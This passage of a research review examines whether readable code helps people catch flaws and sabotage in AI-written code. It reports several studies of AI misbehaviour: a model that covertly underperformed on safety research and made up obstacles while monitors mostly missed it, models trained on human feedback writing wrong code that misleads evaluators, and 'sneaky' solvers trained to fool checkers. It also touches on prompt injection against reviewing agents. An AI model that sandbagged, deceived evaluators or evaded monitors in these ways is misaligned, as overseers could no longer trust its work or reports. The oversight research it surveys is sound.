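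The numbers in the table are not detection rates, because the researchers collected the caught and missed defects separately. They found the caught defects by searching review comments for words such as "race" and "overflow", and the missed ones in the project's bug tracker. Defects that reviewers describe with distinctive words may therefore be overrepresented among those caught. The table also excludes defects that nobody has discovered yet, which are the kind a successful saboteur would leave.

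Familiarity with the code seemed to matter more than general experience. Reviewers who had done a larger share of a file's earlier reviews were more likely to catch a defect in it, while those who had done more reviews overall were slightly less likely to. Paul and colleagues suggest that frequent reviewers may be tired or short of time. Clear code and documentation might give newcomers some of what a file's regular reviewers know, which would help if people become less familiar with code as agents write more of it.

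### When models learn to win approval

Errors can become harder to catch even when nobody intends sabotage. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) compared programs a language model wrote before and after training on human feedback, which rewards output that people approve of. After training, the model's incorrect programs had fewer helper functions and higher cyclomatic complexity. They could still pass every test the human evaluators wrote, and they contained fewer errors that people could spot from a single line.

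This is the most direct evidence that tangled code and missed errors go together in AI-written programs. The programs may have convinced people just by passing the evaluators' tests, so it doesn't prove that the tangled structure misled them. Researchers could test this by rewriting the same incorrect programs more clearly, without fixing the errors, and seeing whether people catch more of them. If they do, teams would have a safety reason to send back needlessly complex changes.

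Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, tried to train models in the opposite direction, so that others could check their work. They used school maths problems and defined a checkable solution by two conditions:

- Completeness: the honest solver's solutions are correct, and the checker accepts them.
- Soundness: the checker rejects every incorrect solution, including those from a solver of the same kind that is trying to fool it.

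In code review, soundness would mean that reviewers catch every flawed change, whoever wrote it. Experiments with unintentional errors test only a weaker version of this, because nobody chose those errors to fool the reviewer. Reviewers could therefore do well in such experiments even if the repository were still easy to sabotage.

Kirchner and colleagues trained a large model to play two roles. It earned rewards for convincing a checker with correct solutions in the helpful role and with incorrect ones in the sneaky role. The checker was a much smaller model, typically with about a thousandth of the computing power, and it learned from both kinds of solution to tell them apart. The researchers repeated this training for several rounds.

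To see whether the results carried over to people, the researchers asked 75 people to judge solutions within 45 seconds each, which gave about 16,000 judgements. When the researchers had trained the model only to get correct answers, its solutions became hard to follow and people judged them less accurately. According to OpenAI, where the researchers worked, people made nearly twice as many errors as they did with less optimised solutions. When the researchers trained the model with the checker instead, people's accuracy rose over the rounds until they could judge its solutions as well as those it wrote before training, even though it now solved more problems. But it solved fewer than the model trained only for correct answers, a loss the researchers call a legibility tax.

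In a pilot with ten people and one minute per solution, people became worse at judging deliberately wrong, or "sneaky", solutions as the model's training continued. The researchers warn that the pilot may be flawed, because people saw the training rounds in order over a month and could have become tired or learned from practice. If the finding is right, the training that makes honest work easier to check also makes dishonest work harder to check. The helpful and sneaky solvers were also the same model with different instructions, so the model that learned to write clearly had practised deception as well.

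The method also seems to need the right gap in ability between the solver and the checker. Training became unstable when the checker was ten times smaller than usual, and people found the solutions hard to judge when the checker was as large as the solver. A team that wanted to use the method for code would first have to find a suitable checker.

### From maths to code

*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) divides the work between two models to avoid the tax. One solves the problem, and the other rewrites the solution to make it easier to check without changing the answer. On 1,024 test problems, the solver got 57.0% right alone and 56.9% with the rewriting step. A model trained with a method similar to Kirchner and colleagues' got 22.3%. Kim and Lee note that this model may have done badly partly because it could not reason before writing its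 solution. They did not test whether people found the rewritten solutions easier to check.

A team could divide programming in the same way, with one agent making the code work and another making it readable. The rewriting agent should preserve the program's behaviour, so it would also preserve any flaw. That could help, because a reviewer would see the flaw in clearer code than its author wrote. In Kim and Lee's experiment, however, the rewriting model learned from a checker that penalised convincing wrong answers, and an agent that only tidies code has no such training.

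Kirchner and colleagues named coding as a next step, but nobody appears to have repeated their experiment with code and then tested human reviewers. Researchers have instead trained models to write code that can be checked by a formal verifier, a program that uses mathematical proof to decide whether code meets a written specification. *Propose, Solve, Verify* (2025) describes a verifier that either accepts or rejects code for a given specification. The code may need extra proof steps for the verifier to accept it.

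*Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) reports that this kind of training raised a model's success rate from 66.1% to 93.5% on the DafnyBench benchmark and from 56.3% to 100% on the SWE-Proof benchmark. The training also used an integrity audit that could overrule the verifier.

A formal verifier applies the same rules whether the author is honest or not, so it protects against sabotage much better than a tidy layout does. But it checks only what the specification requires. If the specification for a payment system leaves out who may issue a refund, the verifier can accept code that lets anyone issue one. People therefore have to review the specification, so it has to be legible. The reported gains are in how much code the verifier accepts, so they don't show that the code or its specification is easier for people to read.

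### Harmless oddities in honest code

In a 2026 audit of nine machine-learning codebases, people assisted by AI models scored an AUROC of 0.68 at telling sabotaged code from honest code, and harmless oddities in the honest code raised their suspicion. This suggests that cleaner code would help by removing some of these oddities, but the audit did not test that idea.

Honest mistakes cause a similar problem. In *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests*, Rabbi, Turzo and colleagues (2026) ran a static analysis tool on 675 security-related pull requests from coding agents. The tool reported at least one new weakness in 104 of them (15.4%). It can be wrong, and there is no sign that any of the weaknesses were deliberate.

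Apparent weaknesses are so common in ordinary work that finding one is little evidence of intent. Suppose that one pull request in a thousand is sabotaged, and that the tool flags every sabotaged one and 15.4% of the rest. Only about one in 155 flagged pull requests would be sabotaged. If cleaner code halved the share of honest pull requests that the tool flagged, about one in 78 would be. Reviewers would have half as many honest pull requests to investigate, but nearly all the flagged ones would still be honest.

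Clean code might therefore help reviewers more with deciding where to look than with proving that someone meant to do harm.

### Work that is worse than it should be

An agent can also undermine a project without adding a flaw, by doing worse work than it could and not saying so. OpenAI reported a case on November 4, 2026, in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*. Its staff had seen its model GPT-6 Astra give up on solutions that worked and make up obstacles. On matched coding tasks, the model completed about 10% of the graded items when the work was presented as safety research, and about 16% when it was presented as research to make models more capable. OpenAI found almost no difference for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

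OpenAI associates the drop with the model's ethical doubts about the work. It says the model arguably should have openly refused many of these tasks, such as teaching models to evade monitoring. It reports that the gap grew during reinforcement learning, that it did not find the exact cause, and that its monitors mostly missed the behaviour.

Readable code could expose part of this. If an agent blames an obstacle in another module, a reviewer can check the excuse more quickly when that module is easy to find and accurately documented. Clear code also makes it easier to notice when a function does only half of what the task required. But the final code doesn't contain the working solution that the agent abandoned, so the reviewer would need a record of the agent's session or earlier versions of the code to find it.

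The reviewer also needs to know how good the work could have been. An agent may look as if it did its best whether it completes 10% or 16% of a hard task. OpenAI could see the difference because it had results for matched tasks under both descriptions. By the standard formula, a team would need about 490 independent graded items in each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap this size. In practice it would need more, because items from the same task tend to succeed or fail together. A person who reviews one pull request at a time has nothing to compare it with, and tidy code could make weak work look better than it is.

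Researchers could test how much legibility helps by collecting full-effort and deliberately weak solutions to the same tasks, and making a clean and a messy version of each. Reviewers would see one version and estimate how much of the task a capable agent could have completed. If legibility helps, reviewers should distinguish weak solutions from full-effort ones more reliably when the code is clean. The experiment should include reviewers who have solved similar problems, since they are the most likely to notice what is missing.

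## How much agent-written code people read in practice

Clear code can help a reviewer only if the reviewer reads it. In 2025, most pull requests from agents in popular GitHub projects had no visible human review. But in projects where both agents and people worked, people's pull requests got human attention about as rarely.

### What the records on GitHub show

*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) studied 33,596 pull requests that coding agents opened in repositories with at least 100 stars, a rough measure of popularity. It also compared agents' and people's pull requests in the repositories that had both. The table gives each kind of review as a share of all pull requests.

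| Pull requests | Number | No recorded review | Only AI reviewers | People and AI | Only people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| By agents, all repositories | 33,596 | 61.4% | 22.7% | 12.0% | 3.9% |
| By agents, shared repositories | 9,616 | 28.9% | 41.0% | 24.4% | 5.7% |
| By people, shared repositories | 5,574 | 34.5% | 34.7% | 14.3% | 16.5% |

In the full sample, people helped review 15.9% of agents' pull requests. In the shared repositories, they helped review 30.1% of agents' pull requests and 30.8% of people's. Low human participation therefore seems to have more to do with these projects than with agents. However, people's pull requests were about three times as likely as agents' to have only human reviewers.

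In the shared repositories, 26% of people's comments on agents' pull requests were instructions to an AI tool, such as a request to fix a failing check, compared with 2% on people's pull requests. Most of the rest counted as human review, but that category includes "LGTM" ("looks good to me") as well as detailed criticism. The 30% figure may therefore overstate how often somebody read the code closely. It may also be too low, because a maintainer can read a change and merge it without commenting.

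The 61.4% figure depends heavily on one agent. OpenAI's Codex accounts for 65% of the pull requests in the sample. Kraishan, who studied the same pull requests, found review records for only 5.4% of Codex's, compared with 51.2% of GitHub Copilot's. Some developers may check Codex's work before they open a pull request, and GitHub would not record those checks.

Among pull requests with review records, Copilot's had an average of 3.6 human reviews and 0.43 requests for changes, while Codex's and Devin's typically had one or two human reviews. Claude Code's had the longest median wait for a first human review, at 12.6 hours compared with one to four hours for the other agents, but its pull requests were also far larger. More reviews don't necessarily mean closer reading, since someone who returns three times to give Copilot instructions may leave three reviews.

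These pull requests date from December 2024 to July 2025, and practice seems to have changed since then. In a different set of GitHub projects, Agarwal and colleagues found that the share of agents' merged pull requests with no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 14% by early 2026, roughly the same as for pull requests written by people.

For 40.1% of agents' pull requests, though, the only reviewer was the person who had given the agent the task. The comparable figure for people's pull requests was 21.5%. Agents' work gets more independent review than people's if that person counts as an independent reviewer, but less if they count as the author. For oversight, they are probably somewhere in between, because they know what they asked for and did not write the code, but are unlikely to notice if they asked for the wrong thing.

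### Whether reviewers become less careful

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) covers 11,429 reviews by 400 people, each of whom had reviewed at least ten pull requests from agents. The overall approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second half. The average number of comments on specific lines fell from 1.01 in the first tenth of people's reviews to 0.79 in the last tenth. Over the same months, approval of pull requests written by people fell in the same repositories.

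Yu and colleagues think the best explanation is habituation, in which reviewers who have approved many changes written by agents start to approve them out of habit. But the agents also improved during 2025. Better changes are more likely to be approved and need fewer comments, so both trends could appear even if people read as carefully as before. Yu and colleagues did not measure the quality of the agents' code. They found that a reviewer's experience predicted approval better than the date did, but each reviewer gains experience as time passes, so the two are hard to separate. A better test would be to plant the same flaws in changes that people review early in their reviewing experience and again later.

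The trend that Agarwal and colleagues found is compatible with this one, because more of the agents' pull requests could get a human review while each review becomes more superficial.

In *Trust but Verify?*, Sakib, Banik and Jadliwala (2026) studied 4,022 pull requests by agents and found that automatic and human review together had missed 81.1% of leaked credentials, such as passwords and access keys, before the code joined the project. People working with the agents had introduced 67.6% of the genuine leaked credentials.

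A line such as `db_password = "maple-4471"` is very easy to understand, and recognising the problem usually takes no knowledge of the rest of the program, so better structure would have done little to help. More likely, nobody read the line, or somebody read it and took the password for a harmless test value. We cannot tell which from the 81.1%, because it does not separate credentials that people saw from those they never looked at. All of these studies except the one by Agarwal and colleagues draw on the same public collection of pull requests, AIDev, so they do not independently confirm each other.

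### What an approval stands for

A recorded approval may not mean that a person read the change. *Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) describes a London startup with three engineers, where agents acted through the engineers' own GitHub accounts. In two weeks of October 2026, the company merged 263 changes into its main code, each with an approval from an account other than the author's. For 71 of them (27%), an agent submitted the only approval through the account of Manji, the technical lead. Manji had made some of those decisions personally and left others to the agent, but no record shows which.

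The other two engineers rated how far they agreed that they had read and understood every changed line in agents' pull requests, and they answered 3 and 4 out of 5. The one who answered 3 had review agents read the diff, run the tests and draft the review, then checked what the agents had found. Both engineers said that review mattered when they tested a change against something outside the diff, such as real data or boundary values. On this account, clear code would help most by showing a reviewer what to test. Two people at one company cannot show how common this is, but their case shows that a count of approvals from human accounts can overstate how much people read.

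Some developers say they have largely stopped reading code. *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (2026) quotes one who writes "These days I don't read much code anymore" and another who still reviews every line. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, quote the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam, who says "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". This matters because agents rarely signal uncertainty, and errors typically come to light only when users actively inspect the output, according to *SWE-chat* (2026), a study of real sessions with coding agents.

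### What reviewers ask for before they start

*Plausible Is Not Enough* reports a survey of 239 practitioners from 31 countries, 78% of whom had reviewed at least ten AI-written pull requests. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* probably reports the same survey, since the two papers share authors.

Given a list, respondents chose the conditions they set before reviewing an AI-written pull request in detail. The most common were passing tests (66.5%), a clear description or statement of intent (56.9%), and evidence that a known person would maintain the code (41.8%). Only 19.2% said they applied the same conditions regardless of the author.

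The survey also included an open-ended question about which review practices people had adopted or dropped. Of the 200 who gave a substantive answer, 119 (59.5%) wanted to know why a change existed, which parts the AI had generated or who would answer for it after the merge. Slightly more (62.5%) described checking more actively, for example by running the code themselves.

Good names and structure reveal little about why a change was made or who is responsible for it. Documentation can record the reason, but a person has to take responsibility. A team that wants people to read agents' changes may therefore need to name an owner and state a purpose before clearer code makes any difference.

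Just over half of respondents (51%) said they were more likely to postpone or skip a very large AI-written pull request if it was not clearly divided into parts. One wrote, "I no longer review broad generated refactors in one pass." Trust in changes by people and by AI differed most for refactoring. If the tests passed, 52.3% were likely to accept a person's refactoring without further explanation, but only 19.7% were likely to accept an AI's. For low-risk clean-up, the figures were 86.2% for a person and 73.6% for an AI. The question about AI always came second and mentioned human explanation, so these gaps may overstate the effect of authorship.

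This is a problem for any team that wants an agent to tidy its repository. The clean-up could make later changes easier to review, but it is the kind of change reviewers are least willing to accept from an AI. Splitting it into small steps would help, though each step would still take time to review.

The survey answers are self-reported. People who volunteer for a survey about code review may also care about it more than most, which could be why they describe stricter reviewing than the GitHub records suggest.

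### Why practitioners think review becomes shallow

In the practitioners' writing that Agarwal and colleagues analysed, poor review most often starts with the volume of agents' code, which leads people to skim. Long periods of heavy review also tire people and make them less willing to review well. Making review faster only addresses the volume problem, because a tired reviewer with more time may still not look closely.

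Another proposed cause is that there may be nobody who can explain the intent behind an agent's change, whereas a reviewer can ask a colleague about theirs. The reviewer then has to guess the purpose from the code and judge the code against that guess. If the agent misunderstood the task, the reviewer may make the same mistake. Tidy code alone would not protect against this, but a specification written before the change would.

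The harm may also build up, because people learn how a program works partly by reviewing changes to it. A team that skims changes this month understands less of the code next month and finds the next review harder. Agarwal and colleagues call this missing understanding comprehension debt. Clear code could slow the buildup by making it easier to catch up, but only for people who still read some of the code. Researchers could test whether the harm builds up by asking reviewers to find planted flaws in two modules, after having them read earlier changes to one carefully and skim earlier changes to the other.

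The practitioners disagree about rules that require human review. Requiring review of every change adds delay, while requiring it only for important changes lets the rest through quickly. Agarwal and colleagues did not measure these effects. Some of the practitioners' writing came from companies that sell review tools, and language models may have written part of it.

### A repository arranged for agents first

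The OpenAI team that Lopopolo describes made human review optional. It started from an empty repository in August 2025 and had Codex write everything, including the tests, the documentation and the tools that check the code. After five months, the team had merged roughly 1,500 pull requests, and the product had about a million lines of code and hundreds of users inside the company. Three engineers directed the work at first, and seven did later.

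Reading all of the code would have been a full-time job for each engineer. The million lines were spread over 1,500 pull requests, or about 670 lines each. At 3.5 pull requests per engineer per day, each engineer would have had about 2,300 new lines to read daily. This would take more than ten hours at the 16 seconds a line that reviewers spent on the small change in Baum and colleagues' experiment. It would take about 2 to 4.5 hours at the 3 to 7 seconds a line they spent on large changes, where they missed about two-thirds of the defects. These estimates are rough, partly because they ignore lines that agents rewrote or deleted.

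The team organized the repository primarily for agents to read. Lopopolo explains that Codex can use only what it can reach while it works, so the team moved knowledge from chats and people's heads into files. Each area of the product has the same fixed layers, from data types to the user interface, and automatic checks reject code that depends on a layer in the wrong direction. Other checks limit file size and enforce naming rules.

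Many of these choices should also help people, but some may not. Lopopolo does not report how well human reviewers could work with the code, so the last column below is an assessment based on how each choice works.

| Choice | What it does for Codex | What it may do for a human reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed layers with automatic checks | Makes it predictable where code belongs | Rules out some mistakes before review and narrows the search for others |
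| A guide of about 100 lines that points to fuller documents | Leaves room in its limited working context | Gives a newcomer a place to start |
| Plans and decision logs kept with the code | Explains earlier choices | Restores some of the lost intent, if the logs are accurate |
| Videos of a bug before and after the fix | Lets it demonstrate its work | Shows the result without any reading, but only for the case in the video |
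| Its own versions of some library functions | Lets it read and change all the code involved | Adds unfamiliar code where there could be a library the reviewer already knows |
| Error messages that explain how to repair a violation | Lets it correct itself | Helps little unless the person is editing the code |

The biggest difference is that an agent can search a large set of documents in seconds, while a person who has to read fifteen of them before judging a change may not bother. Codex also writes the documents. Another agent regularly looks for outdated ones, but a confident, wrong explanation could still mislead both people and agents. Codex writes the checks too, so if it made a mistake in the rule about layers, every later change could pass the faulty check. An engineer with a free hour might therefore learn more from reading the rules than from another pull request.

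Codex copied patterns already in the repository, including poor ones, and the engineers at first spent every Friday cleaning up the results. They then wrote down a set of principles and had agents look for violations and open small refactoring pull requests. Lopopolo writes that a person could review most of these pull requests in under a minute, and that they were then merged automatically. This is one answer to reviewers' dislike of broad generated refactoring, but a minute is only enough time to confirm that a change looks mechanical, and too little to find a subtle change in behaviour.

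The account gives no detection rate, so it shows that a team can work this way but not how safely. OpenAI also sells Codex. Lopopolo defends merging quickly on the grounds that, with so much output, "corrections are cheap, and waiting is expensive". This holds for mistakes that somebody notices and can undo, which probably include most mistakes in an internal test product, but not for a leak of customers' data. Lopopolo also says that the same policy would be irresponsible for a team with little output, and that nobody yet knows how well such a repository stays coherent over several years.

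### The case for ending mandatory human review

In *The End of Code Review*, Monperrus (2026) argues that other teams should follow. He says people expect review to find defects, enforce style, spread knowledge and keep the team aware of changes, and agents can now do all of this faster and at lower cost. He also thinks that having people check agents' code won't work in the long run, because reviewers cannot keep up with the volume and agents' mistakes look plausible. He argues that people end up approving whatever looks right and passes the tests, so review delays the work and gives a false sense of safety.

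Monperrus would keep human approval for high-risk changes, new kinds of architecture and regulated code for which a named person must answer. An independent agent would review most other changes and call in a person if it was uncertain or if the change crossed a set risk threshold.

The GitHub records and the startup's approvals fit his description of human review as often superficial, but they do not show that agents would do better. His paper has no new experiment. Much of the existing evidence it combines concerns how many reported software issues agents can fix, which is a different task from noticing an unreported flaw in someone else's change. His case is stronger for style and routine checks, since automatic tools already do much of that work.

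Whether human review is still worthwhile depends on how much it catches that AI reviewers miss. Suppose people catch 60% of flaws and an AI reviewer catches 80%. If their misses are unrelated, 8% of flaws get past both, and removing the people raises this to 20%. If the AI reviewer already catches everything the people would, 20% get through with or without them. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* tested AI reviewers, and its results suggest that they catch only some of the same bugs as people. Even the best AI reviewer missed about a fifth of the bugs that people had caught before merging, but it also caught nearly two-thirds of those that people had missed until later. These results support using AI reviewers alongside people rather than in place of them.

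### What happens to the independent check

A second AI reviewer could replace the person in that calculation. If two AI reviewers each catch 80% of flaws and their misses are independent, only 4% of flaws get past both, but if they miss the same flaws, 20% do. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) warns that reviewers built on the same model as the coding agent may share its blind spots. Monperrus acknowledges this risk and proposes using several agents based on different models, including some specialised for security. That should help with accidental mistakes, though models from different companies may still learn similar habits from similar data. He also concedes that an attacker could hide instructions to the reviewing agent in the code, and that nobody has fully solved this.

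The objection is more serious if people worry that the model itself might act against its users. A review by a copy of that model cannot provide independent evidence that the model is trustworthy, however many bugs the copy finds.

Keeping a person in the process does not guarantee an independent review either. At the startup, an engineer checked the findings that the review agents reported, but Manji points out that such a reviewer may also miss whatever the agents left out. Readable code could help by making it more practical for a person to look at the change before seeing the agents' comments. Monperrus's rule for calling in people has a similar weakness, because if the agents decide which changes are uncertain, a flaw that none of them recognises will never reach a person.

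People could partly fix this by reading a small random sample of the changes that agents had approved, with enough time to do it properly, and estimating how many flaws the agents miss. Bodkin and colleagues propose related "comprehension audits" for AI companies. Auditors would pick a piece of work and ask the people responsible to explain it without help from AI, and a failure would pause any release that depends on the work. If those people could not explain a quarter of the work, 17 randomly chosen audits would have a 99% chance of finding at least one such case. If they could not explain 5% of it, the auditors would need 90 audits for the same chance.

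The audits also address Monperrus's point about spreading knowledge. He says agents can write an explanation of any change on request, but people learn nothing from explanations they don't read. Bodkin and colleagues also cite experiments in which developers who learned a new programming library with AI help understood it less well. An audit would show whether anyone on the team understood the code. Clear code should make it easier to gain that understanding, and the audits, unlike line-by-line review, would not require anyone to read everything.

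Teams could also check code without reading it. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) compares this with relying on compilers, which translate programs into machine instructions that hardly anyone inspects, but notes that agents, unlike compilers, guess at unclear instructions and may change their own tests. In *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026), agents built software with machine-checked proofs and no human code review. The paper warns that agents can produce convincing evidence for incorrect software just as easily, so its design trusts no agent by default and protects the specifications from them. People would still have to review the specifications, as with any formal verifier.
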